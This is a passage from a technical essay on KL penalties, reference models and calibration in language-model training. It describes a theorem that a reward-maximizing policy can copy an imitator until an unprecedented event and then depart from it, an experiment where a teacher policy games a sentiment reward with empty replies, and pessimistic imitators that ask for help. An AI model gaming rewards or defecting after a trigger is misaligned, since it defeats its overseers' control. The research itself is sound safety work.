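The paper's first theorem generalizes the argument. Its imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that includes every program that might have produced the demonstrator's behaviour and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. Once an unprecedented event occurs, meaning one that has not happened before in the history, the theorem guarantees a policy with nearly the maximum expected reward whose KL divergence from the imitator stays below a bound. This bound is the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the reward function, the event and a number that fixes the target reward, plus a constant. It has no term for the number of demonstrations, so more training data does not by itself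 make the anchor more restrictive in new situations.

The proof amends every program that the imitator considers by adding an instruction to behave as before until the event occurs, and to maximize the reward from then on. If the instruction takes 20 bits, each amended program starts with about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it changes that ratio. Together, the amended programs have at least that fraction of the total weight, and all of them maximize the reward after the event. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the maximizer gives it. This limits the KL divergence to 20 · log 2, or 13.9 nats, however long the episode lasts.

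Cohen and colleagues also prove that unprecedented events with short descriptions never run out, since even the arrival of a particular time step counts as one. An optimizer therefore doesn't need a power cut. Its policy can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence, until a convenient event occurs, and then depart from it.

No real training run can meet the theorem's assumptions, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly or give an optimizer unlimited computation. The constant in the bound depends on the programming language and could be larger than any divergence a developer would allow. The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator. Whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward, and Cohen and colleagues have in mind rewards that would be bad to nearly maximize. Language models do minimize the same prediction loss that a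 Bayesian would, but experiments are needed to find out how much probability they leave for odd behaviour in new situations.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an open-weight base model, generated the student's lines and also served as the reference for the policy, which generated the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

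They first tried the usual constant penalty but had trouble setting its strength. The policy found a strategy whose reward far outweighed a weak penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning much. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode, and raised the budget gradually during training.

The policy drifted towards empty replies. When the teacher's reply is empty, the student's next reply tends to be empty too, and the classifier reliably gives it a neutral 0.5. Short turns also fit more of these rewards into one transcript. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for that switch, and the teacher produced empty replies less reliably. In both cases the first few replies used most of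 the budget, and later empty replies used little more of it, as in the power-cut example.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged the untrained base model's transcript better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the total budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The divergence per token had halved, so a developer watching only that number would have thought the policy was closer to the reference. Cohen and colleagues recommend looking at the total divergence instead.

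A budget of 10 nats is enough to reach behaviour to which the reference gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you" in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the policy was further from the people who produced the training text than from the reference model that imitates them. This is a plausible guess about the data, but they did not measure it.

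As Cohen and colleagues say, the experiment does not test one step of the theory. In the proof, the harmful policy is easy to describe because it maximizes the reward, whereas silence is easy to describe whatever the reward is. The experiment also did not include an unprecedented event. Because every run used the same reference, it cannot show whether a reference with more confidence in normal conversation would have prevented the drift. It does show that an optimizer can turn a behaviour with a small probability under the reference into the policy's main behaviour within a fairly tight KL budget. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the seven runs, with a budget of 10 nats, which earned much less reward than the others, as insufficiently optimized.

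### Taking the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a reference model that gives low probability to anything the demonstrator might not do, and asks for help when this leaves it without enough basis to choose an action. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reviews several earlier imitators that ask for help. Zhang and Cho (2017) had a separate function predict the imitator's error and asked the demonstrator when the prediction passed a threshold. Hoque and colleagues (2021) kept asking until the predicted error fell below a second, lower threshold, which meant more questions but fewer interruptions. Menda and colleagues (2019) handed control to the demonstrator when several imitators disagreed. These experiments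 all took place in settings that restart after a failure, whereas Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted guarantees for settings that never restart, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

Their imitator keeps a weight for each possible model of the demonstrator and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it treats a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If the plausible models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

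They illustrate this with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly don't follow the client's preferred pattern. There are about half a million possible models of the agent. At one point the plausible models gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit.

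The guarantees depend on the true demonstrator being one of the models considered. If it is, the probability that it always stays in the plausible set is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Requests for help become rarer over time, and an event that would have been very unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. The bounds are extremely loose, though, and the travel agent's imitator did far better than they guarantee. With w at one in a thousand and α at one in 100,000, the true demonstrator stays in the set with a probability of at least 99%, but the upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ times the number of actions.

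A KL penalty towards this imitator is at least as strict as one towards the real demonstrator. As long as the true demonstrator is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The logarithm in the KL formula is therefore at least as large, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability and no finite KL budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance offers no such protection. Under a limit on that distance, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

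No one has a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the plausible set, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) proves that, in the setting it studies, any algorithm that avoids irreparable errors by asking for help also earns high reward in the long run. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) change the agent's beliefs about reward instead of its reference. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of good rewards, it becomes wary of new schemes,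 and it hands control to a safe mentor when the value it predicts drops too low.

### When the plausible models share a misconception

The pessimistic imitator's effect depends on whether its plausible models disagree. Suppose four equally plausible models answer the thulium question, each giving 0.997 to a different chemist and 0.001 to each of the other three. Their average gives every name 0.25, the same as the uncertain reference. The pessimistic imitator gives every name 0.001 and asks for help with probability 0.996, so the KL penalty for answering with any one name rises from 1.39 to 6.91 nats.

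We can treat asking for help as a fifth option that earns no reward. If a faulty reward favours one wrong chemist by 1, then at β = 0.2 the policy now gives that name with a probability of only 0.13, down from 0.98, and asks for help with a probability of 0.87. With a correct reward, it also gives Cleve's name with a probability of only 0.13. But if the demonstrator knows the answer, the requests for help make up for nearly all of this loss.

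On the seasons question, suppose all four models give 0.997 to the distance from the Sun and 0.001 to each other answer. Each answer's lowest probability then equals its average, and the lowest probabilities add up to 1, which leaves no probability for asking for help. The pessimistic imitator therefore matches the confidently mistaken reference, and the remedy has no effect.

The pessimistic imitator can also make matters worse. Suppose one of the four models has partly learned the true cause and gives the tilt of the axis a probability of 0.2 and the distance 0.798. The average probability for tilt across the models is about 0.05, and a correct reward raises it to 0.89. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability, 0.001, so the same reward raises tilt only to 0.13. The models' disagreement leads the policy to ask for help with a probability of 0.17, but even if the demonstrator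 always answers correctly, the policy ends up with the correct answer only about 30% of the time.

The demonstrator may also hold the misconception. The guarantees concern how closely the policy resembles the demonstrator, and a demonstrator who thinks the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons will say so when asked. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that any penalty that keeps a policy from behaving in radically inhuman ways could limit how far it surpasses humans, and they expect their method to allow only "decently-superhuman performance".

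Readers raised the same point in a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what the demonstrator could not. Another replied that if we can judge a new situation from past rewards, we may also be able to infer from past behaviour what is normal there. A third answered that rewards often generalize further than behaviour, since a person can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that led to it. The third argument seems right for cases like these, where the result is easy to check, but it helps less with a popular misconception, because a judge who shares the misconception will not recognize the correct answer.

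## How well calibrated pretrained and fine-tuned models are

The 60/40 and 88/12 references are hypothetical, but developers have to choose among real models. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are nearly perfectly calibrated when they give short answers. Post-trained models, which are trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards, are the usual references and tend to be overconfident.

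### Confidence in an answer, whatever its wording

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used sampling to estimate a model's total probability for an answer over all its wordings. They gave each model five example questions with answers, followed by a new question. They then drew 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence was the share of responses in the largest group, and the model was counted as right if that group matched the answer key.

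They tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

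Models answered with a word or phrase, with a full sentence or, on mathematics questions only, with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. There were more than 650 evaluations in total.

The usual summary of such results is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the questions into groups by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

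where n_b is the number of questions in group b and N is the total. A value of 0 is perfect. Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version that behaves much like groups 0.05 wide.

On all four datasets, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. The calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 are typical of the base models but rather extreme for the post-trained ones.

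| Qwen3 size | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, phrase | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.947 is possible only if the model gives almost the same answer every time and is right on at most about 5% of the questions. Trouble with the answer format may partly explain such low accuracy. On the same dataset, the three errors for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 are between 0.11 and 0.22.

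Size made no clear difference to the base models' calibration. Even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, though they got far fewer questions right. The SimpleQA result matters most for the choice of reference, because a calibrated model that gets most questions wrong must have low confidence on most of them. So on obscure facts, a base model looks much more like the uncertain reference than the confidently mistaken one.

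Base models that reasoned before answering were instead underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 responses gave a different one. As an anchor, such a model protects correct answers less than its accuracy would justify. Suppose it gives the true answer probability 0.6 and each of four false answers 0.1, on questions where its top answer is right 95% of the time. If a faulty reward scores one false answer 1 higher than every other answer, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 gives that false answer with probability 0.94. If the reference instead gave the true answer 0.95 and split the rest evenly, the probability would be 0.65.

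The measurement covers only the model's top answer, but the KL penalty for correcting an error depends on the probability the model gives the true answer. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is calibrated whether it gives the true answer a probability of 0.1 or 0.0001 on the questions it gets wrong. Sampling 50 responses would rarely show how small that probability is, since an answer with probability 0.001 appears in only about 5% of such batches. The evidence shows that base models are seldom overconfident on average, but it doesn't give the KL penalty for each correction.

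### Why predicting text produces calibration

Pretraining does not directly reward calibration. Nakkiran et al. (ICLR 2026) explain calibration as a by-product of minimizing the prediction loss.

Suppose a base model gives its top answer 0.7 on a large group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. A simple rule would lower its loss: whenever the top answer has probability 0.7, reduce it to 0.6 and scale up the other answers. The average saving per question is

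0.6 · log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats.

The 88/12 reference could reduce its log loss by much more. Lowering its confidence from 0.997 to 0.88 on every question would cut the loss from 0.83 to 0.50 nats, with no new knowledge about the questions. A model trained on questions like these would probably have learned this simple adjustment.

In general, the rule multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by exp(τ(c)), where τ is a function of the model's confidence c, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. This is the formula for π* with τ(c) in place of r/β. The argument from the rule to calibration has three steps, and only the first has a full proof.

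1. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this form lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this, along with an approximate version in which the avoidable loss is at least twice the square of the calibration error. A gap of 0.1 therefore implies at least 0.02 nats of avoidable loss, close to the 0.023 in the example.
2. Pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, which they take from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues. A related but weaker theorem supports it: if small networks can represent a set of improvements, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves none of them unused.
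3. The rule is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer in advance. A model writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" less likely may mean changing the very first token, before any answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could apply the rule if it had the probability of the top answer at each point in the response. They do not prove that training would produce such a circuit.

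They tested the whole chain with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on GSM8K. For each combination of size and answer style, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model was usually well calibrated. The add-on did badly for models that reasoned before answering and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. This fits the explanation, since the outcome of a long calculation is hard to predict before it starts, but the evidence is a correlation across 15 combinations in one model family.

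The explanation gives no reason to expect models trained on rewards or preferences to be calibrated. Such training doesn't minimize the prediction loss, so a model can be badly overconfident even when its actual objective can't be improved further.

### What post-training does to confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one lineage. The first was the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1. The second was a version of Zephyr made by supervised fine-tuning on example responses to instructions, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. The third was trained further with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is the result one would expect from the loss argument, but it comes from only one lineage.

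Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of open-weight models, each made up of a pretrained model and its post-trained version. The pairs cover two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, they ran each post-trained model both on plain text and inside its chat template, which marks who wrote each message. The averages over the six pairs are as follows.

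| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Most of the loss of calibration came from fine-tuning, and the chat template added a little more. The size of the loss varied widely between models. With the chat template, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma. The Brier score also got worse, even though accuracy improved. This score is the mean squared difference between the probability of an option and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so it penalizes ignorance as well as miscalibration.

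Instruction tuning can change a model's confidence with almost no change in its accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, Mistral's accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.7%, while its ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.223. ECE based on answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, although for Llama on grade-school science it rose only from 0.080 to 0.085.

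Reinforcement learning can make a post-trained model even more confident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with Group Relative Policy Optimization on mathematics with verifiable answers, then testing it on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Its reasoning became more accurate, but it also became more confident when it was wrong. The test set is small, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

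Supervised fine-tuning may harm calibration more than the Mistral comparison suggests. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were less calibrated than their base versions in every language tested, and that softening the target labels in the instruction data reduced the harm. If the data for supervised tuning can cause overconfidence, the type of loss cannot be the only cause. The loss may keep a model calibrated only on the data it trains on, and instruction data covers a much narrower range than pretraining text.

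### Asking a model how sure it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show why asking a reference model how confident it is can mislead a developer. They gave the model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed that answer in either the model's own earlier message or the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options, using three ways of asking.

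Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average increase was 16 percentage points when confidence was the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". Only one of the four options can be correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases of 8 to 22 points.

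The two 2026 studies differ on whether post-training improves the calibration of stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found base models better calibrated under every way of asking they tested. Proskurina and colleagues found that the ECE of stated percentages fell after instruction tuning in six of their nine comparisons. For Llama on grade-school science, it fell from 0.330 to 0.085.

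The difference probably comes from which answers the models had to rate. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. The base version of Llama chose correctly 82% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 49%, so a general rise in confidence brought the two closer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, and three quarters of the options were wrong, so a general rise in confidence makes calibration worse.

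The KL penalty uses the probabilities the reference assigns to answers, not its stated confidence, and the two comparisons agree on those probabilities. The penalty on a correction can therefore be very large even when the reference's stated confidence is low.

### A base model or a post-trained model as the anchor

Overconfidence can greatly increase the KL divergence needed to correct an error. Suppose a base model gives its top answer probability 0.7 and each of three others 0.1, and its top answer is right 70% of the time. Suppose post-training then multiplies the odds of the top answer by 148, the factor for a reward margin of 1 at β = 0.2, whether or not that answer is correct. Confidence rises to 0.997 while accuracy stays at 70%. When the top answer is wrong, the KL divergence needed to move all probability to the correct answer rises from 2.30 to 6.95 nats. The model is now confidently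 mistaken on 30% of the questions, and it may be the reference for the next round of training.

Which of these two models is the better anchor depends on the judge. In this example, the judge gives one extra unit of reward to the true answer on some questions and to a random false answer on the rest, and its errors are unrelated to the reference model's. At β = 0.2, the expected results per 100 questions are as follows.

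| Judge is right on | Correct answers, calibrated anchor | Correct answers, overconfident anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 60 questions | 60 | 69 |
| 70 questions | 70 | 70 |
| 80 questions | 79 | 71 |

The policy trained from the less confident anchor follows the judge more closely, as with the 60/40 and 88/12 references. The calibrated anchor is therefore better only when the judge is more accurate than the reference.

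If a developer trusts the judge that far, the measurements support using a base model as the anchor, but this has practical drawbacks. A base model assigns low probability to an assistant's style and format, so part of the KL penalty would apply to how an answer is written rather than to its content. The good calibration results also come from prompts with five worked examples, which chat prompts normally lack. On tasks that need long reasoning, the base models were underconfident, so their calibration advantage shrinks or disappears.

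A model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference or reward training might be a reasonable compromise. It already writes like an assistant, and in the Mistral lineage it was better calibrated than the DPO model. The multilingual result is a reason to measure calibration for each model instead of assuming it. Developers sometimes use an anchor that has already been through reinforcement learning, which looks like the worst choice for calibration.

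Published documentation is not enough to choose a reference model by its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although the earlier GPT-4 report had included some. Methods exist for restoring calibration after post-training, but a developer has to measure miscalibration before correcting it.

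### Calibrated on which questions?

All of these figures are averages over a benchmark, and a model calibrated on the whole benchmark can still be badly overconfident on some group of questions.

The local-loss argument helps identify where calibration is likely to fail. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to a model that is calibrated on several sets of questions at once. This requires that no simple rule lowers the loss, even one that takes into account which set a question belongs to. Pretraining can be expected to achieve this only if the model can easily recognize the sets. Grade-school word problems and trivia are easy to tell apart, so a single model can be calibrated on both.

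The questions a model gets wrong are much harder for it to recognize, because it has to detect its own errors. When it cannot, it gives them the same confidence as other questions that look similar, and that confidence reflects its accuracy on the whole group.

A model's uncertainty can also depend on how a question is worded. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model may give very different distributions of answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and to a paraphrase of it. On two sets of factual questions, they found that sampling answers across several paraphrases gave a better indication of whether the answer was right than sampling repeatedly with one wording. The KL penalty depends on the exact prompt used in training, so a reference that looks suitably unsure with a benchmark's wording could still give the correct answer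 a low probability, and therefore a large penalty, with another wording.

The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining data. This is reasonable for trivia and school mathematics, but less so for new research questions, where a stronger policy might add the most. Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly say they would not expect even base models to be calibrated on questions built around common human misconceptions.

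## Popular false beliefs as a source of confident error

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models are calibrated, but their explanation depends on people mostly writing true answers. When most people repeat a misconception, a model can predict text perfectly and still be confidently wrong about the world.

### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

Suppose 1,000 training documents explain why summer is warmer than winter. In 900 of them the explanation is the Earth's distance from the Sun, and in 100 it is the tilt of the axis. If a model gives distance a probability of q and tilt the rest, its average prediction loss on these explanations is

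−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.9. The model is then calibrated to the text, because the explanation it expects 90% of the time appears 90% of the time. It is not calibrated to the truth, because on this question it is 90% confident and always wrong.

Further training on the same documents would not correct this error. Lowering the model's confidence in distance to 0.5 would increase its loss by 0.37 nats per document, and raising its confidence in tilt to 0.9 would increase it by 1.76. The training pressure that removes ordinary overconfidence therefore preserves this error.

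Putting all probability on the true explanation gives a KL divergence from the reference of −log 0.1, or 2.30 nats. This is more than the 1.39 nats for the uncertain reference in the four-answer example but far less than the 6.91 nats for the confidently mistaken one. With a perfect judge and β = 0.2, training would raise the probability of tilt from 0.10 to 0.94. Imitation alone would produce a divergence of 6.91 nats only if just one document in 1,000 gave the true explanation.

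Such extreme cases are probably rare among well-known misconceptions, because a belief usually becomes known as a misconception when people write that it is false. If 300 more documents debunked the distance theory, the share of documents with the true explanation would rise to 400 in 1,300, and the KL divergence needed to correct the model would fall to 1.18 nats. The risk seems greater for errors that almost nobody has noticed yet.

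The KL divergence required to always state the truth also depends on the prompt, because a good predictor adapts to the kind of document it is continuing. Suppose 900 of the original documents are casual and contain the misconception 98% of the time, while the other 100 are reference works and contain it 18% of the time. The overall share is still 90%, but the truth has a probability of 0.02 after a casual prompt and 0.82 after a prompt that reads like an encyclopedia. The required divergence is therefore 3.91 nats after the casual prompt and 0.20 nats after the encyclopedic one.

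### Falsehoods learned by imitation

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training data. The paper introduces a benchmark of 817 short questions designed to provoke such answers, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracies. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

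TruthfulQA selected its questions in two rounds. It first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and dropped the ones the model consistently got right over several random samples, which left 437. It then used the experience to write another 380, which it did not test on GPT-3. The selection makes GPT-3 look worse than it would on a random sample of misconceptions.

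An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures, on a sample of 250 questions. Changing GPT-3's prompt changed how often it was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the prompt that encouraged truthfulness seems to have made it more evasive without making it more knowledgeable.

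Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless description of mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. These were all base models. UnifiedQA, which was fine-tuned on question answering, was more truthful but gave the least informative answers.

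Small models could score well by saying little, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models can't evade the question. Lin and colleagues also checked in two ways whether awkward phrasing had caused the larger models' errors. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. When they paraphrased the original questions, scores barely changed. Both results are consistent with imitation, though the questions could still exploit some weakness that larger models share in handling meaning.

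Imitation also gives a simple reason for the trend. A small model that has learned little about the seasons might spread its probability evenly over four explanations. A policy that always gives the true one would then have a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the model. As the model gets better at predicting the documents, its probabilities approach the explanations' frequencies in them, and the divergence rises to 2.30 nats, which makes the model a worse anchor on that question.

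Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than increasing model size. The first models trained on human feedback or given web search improved, but they still scored well below the human baseline.

### What a TruthfulQA score leaves out

Accuracy does not determine the price of the truth, because it shows only which answer the model ranks first.

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA comes closer. It computes the likelihood of each listed answer separately and scores a question by the true answers' share of the total. In 2021, no model did significantly better than random guessing on this measure. But the benchmark averages this share over questions, and the KL divergence required to move all probability to the true answers can differ greatly between models with the same average. Suppose two models both average 0.25. The first gives the true answers 0.25 on every question, so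 the average divergence is 1.39 nats. The second gives them 0.997 on a quarter of the questions and 0.001 on the rest, so the average divergence is 5.18 nats.

Wording also distorts the shares. The likelihood of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so ten extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, lower a true answer's log-likelihood by 6.93 nats relative to a shorter false one. This difference is as large as the KL penalty for the truth under the confidently mistaken reference, but it does not depend on what the model treats as true.

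Bang, Ji and colleagues (*HalluLens*, 2025) found similar problems when they ran the benchmark on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They used the variant most papers now report, which marks a model right if it gives the true option the highest likelihood. By their count, the model's answers to more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, were marked wrong but could have been factually correct. They suspect that a model often prefers an option because the option's tone resembles the model's own style.

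That count implies that the model's official score is at most about 75%, and an unknown part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. The count probably overstates the problem, however, because Bang and colleagues let the model write full answers when looking for the causes of its errors. A model can explain a belief correctly at length and still give the false sentence a higher probability than the listed true one, and the KL penalty depends on those probabilities. Most of the team also worked at Meta, which makes Llama.

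Their objections to the answer key are easier to check:

- The key denies that there is strong evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, which some studies dispute.
- It states that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. The question does not mention recreational use, and Thailand decriminalized cannabis for a time after the benchmark appeared.
- It holds that "WIKI" does not stand for anything, so a model that traces the word to Hawaiian gets no credit.
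- Some of the listed correct answers are refusals, such as "I have no comment."

Lin and colleagues had estimated that outsiders would disagree with their answer key on 6–7% of questions, based on one outside researcher who checked 100 questions and the person who answered 250. They thought some of the disagreement came from the outsiders' own mistakes.

TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and Bang and colleagues describe it as saturated because its questions have entered training data. A model trained on its answers may give them a high probability while keeping misconceptions that no benchmark covers. A high score from a base or post-trained model of 2025 or 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a policy using that model as its reference would incur only a small KL penalty for moving to correct answers. The same caution applies to TruthfulQA scores reported after KL-penalized training.

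### Wrong answers and famous names

A model can favour a wrong answer because many people believe it, or just because its words are common. A model that never learned that Cleve discovered thulium might favour Berzelius, whose name appears far more often, even though few documents credit him with the discovery.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in six post-trained models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and four Qwen models). They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured a name's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to it. For the questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong, the medians were as follows.

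| Question | Popularity of the right answer | Popularity of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film director | 21 | 5 |
| Song performer | 31.5 | 39 |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 |

The model's wrong answers were strongly skewed towards popular names on birthplace questions and slightly on song questions, but on film questions they were typically more obscure than the right answers. Depending on the type of question, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in about 40% to 70% of cases. The share would have been around half if the model had picked its wrong answers at random from the right answers to other questions.

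When asked for birthplaces, the model kept naming the same places, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Guessing a big city is sensible when you don't know where someone was born, and it would do little harm in an anchor if the model gave each guess a low probability. But the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 0.74 for birthplaces and 0.765 across all three types of question.

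Those figures are averages over the tokens of an answer, so they overstate the probability of the whole answer. If the first token of a name has a probability of 0.3 and the next three have 0.95 each, the average is 0.79, but the whole name has a probability of only 0.26. The remaining 0.74 could include substantial probability for the correct answer.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in a wrong answer when it is popular or often appears in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. Shared appearances had the clearest effect. With other measures of popularity held constant, their correlation with confidence among wrong answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs, but was close to zero for birthplaces. The correlation did not weaken with size among the three Qwen2.5 models.

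Ni and colleagues suggest that models fall back on familiar alternatives and are then overconfident in them, but they have not demonstrated this combined effect. The shift towards popular names was strongest on birthplaces, where confidence was only weakly related to popularity. They plausibly attribute the weak relationship to limited variation, since nearly all the guesses were well-known cities and players rarely share an article with their birthplace. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

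### Multiple-choice questions with popular wrong options

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of popularity more directly by keeping each question fixed and changing the wrong options. It used 12,210 questions from four datasets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and Wikipedia page views determined which appeared in each of six conditions. The team tested 22 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Judging by their names, 16 are base models. The other six are post-trained: three Gemma models, Falcon-7B-Instruct, Zephyr and Phi-4.

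The table gives average accuracy over all models and datasets. It also gives accuracy and average confidence on the EntityQuestions dataset for Llama-3-8B, which is listed under the base model's name, and for the post-trained Gemma-2-9B.

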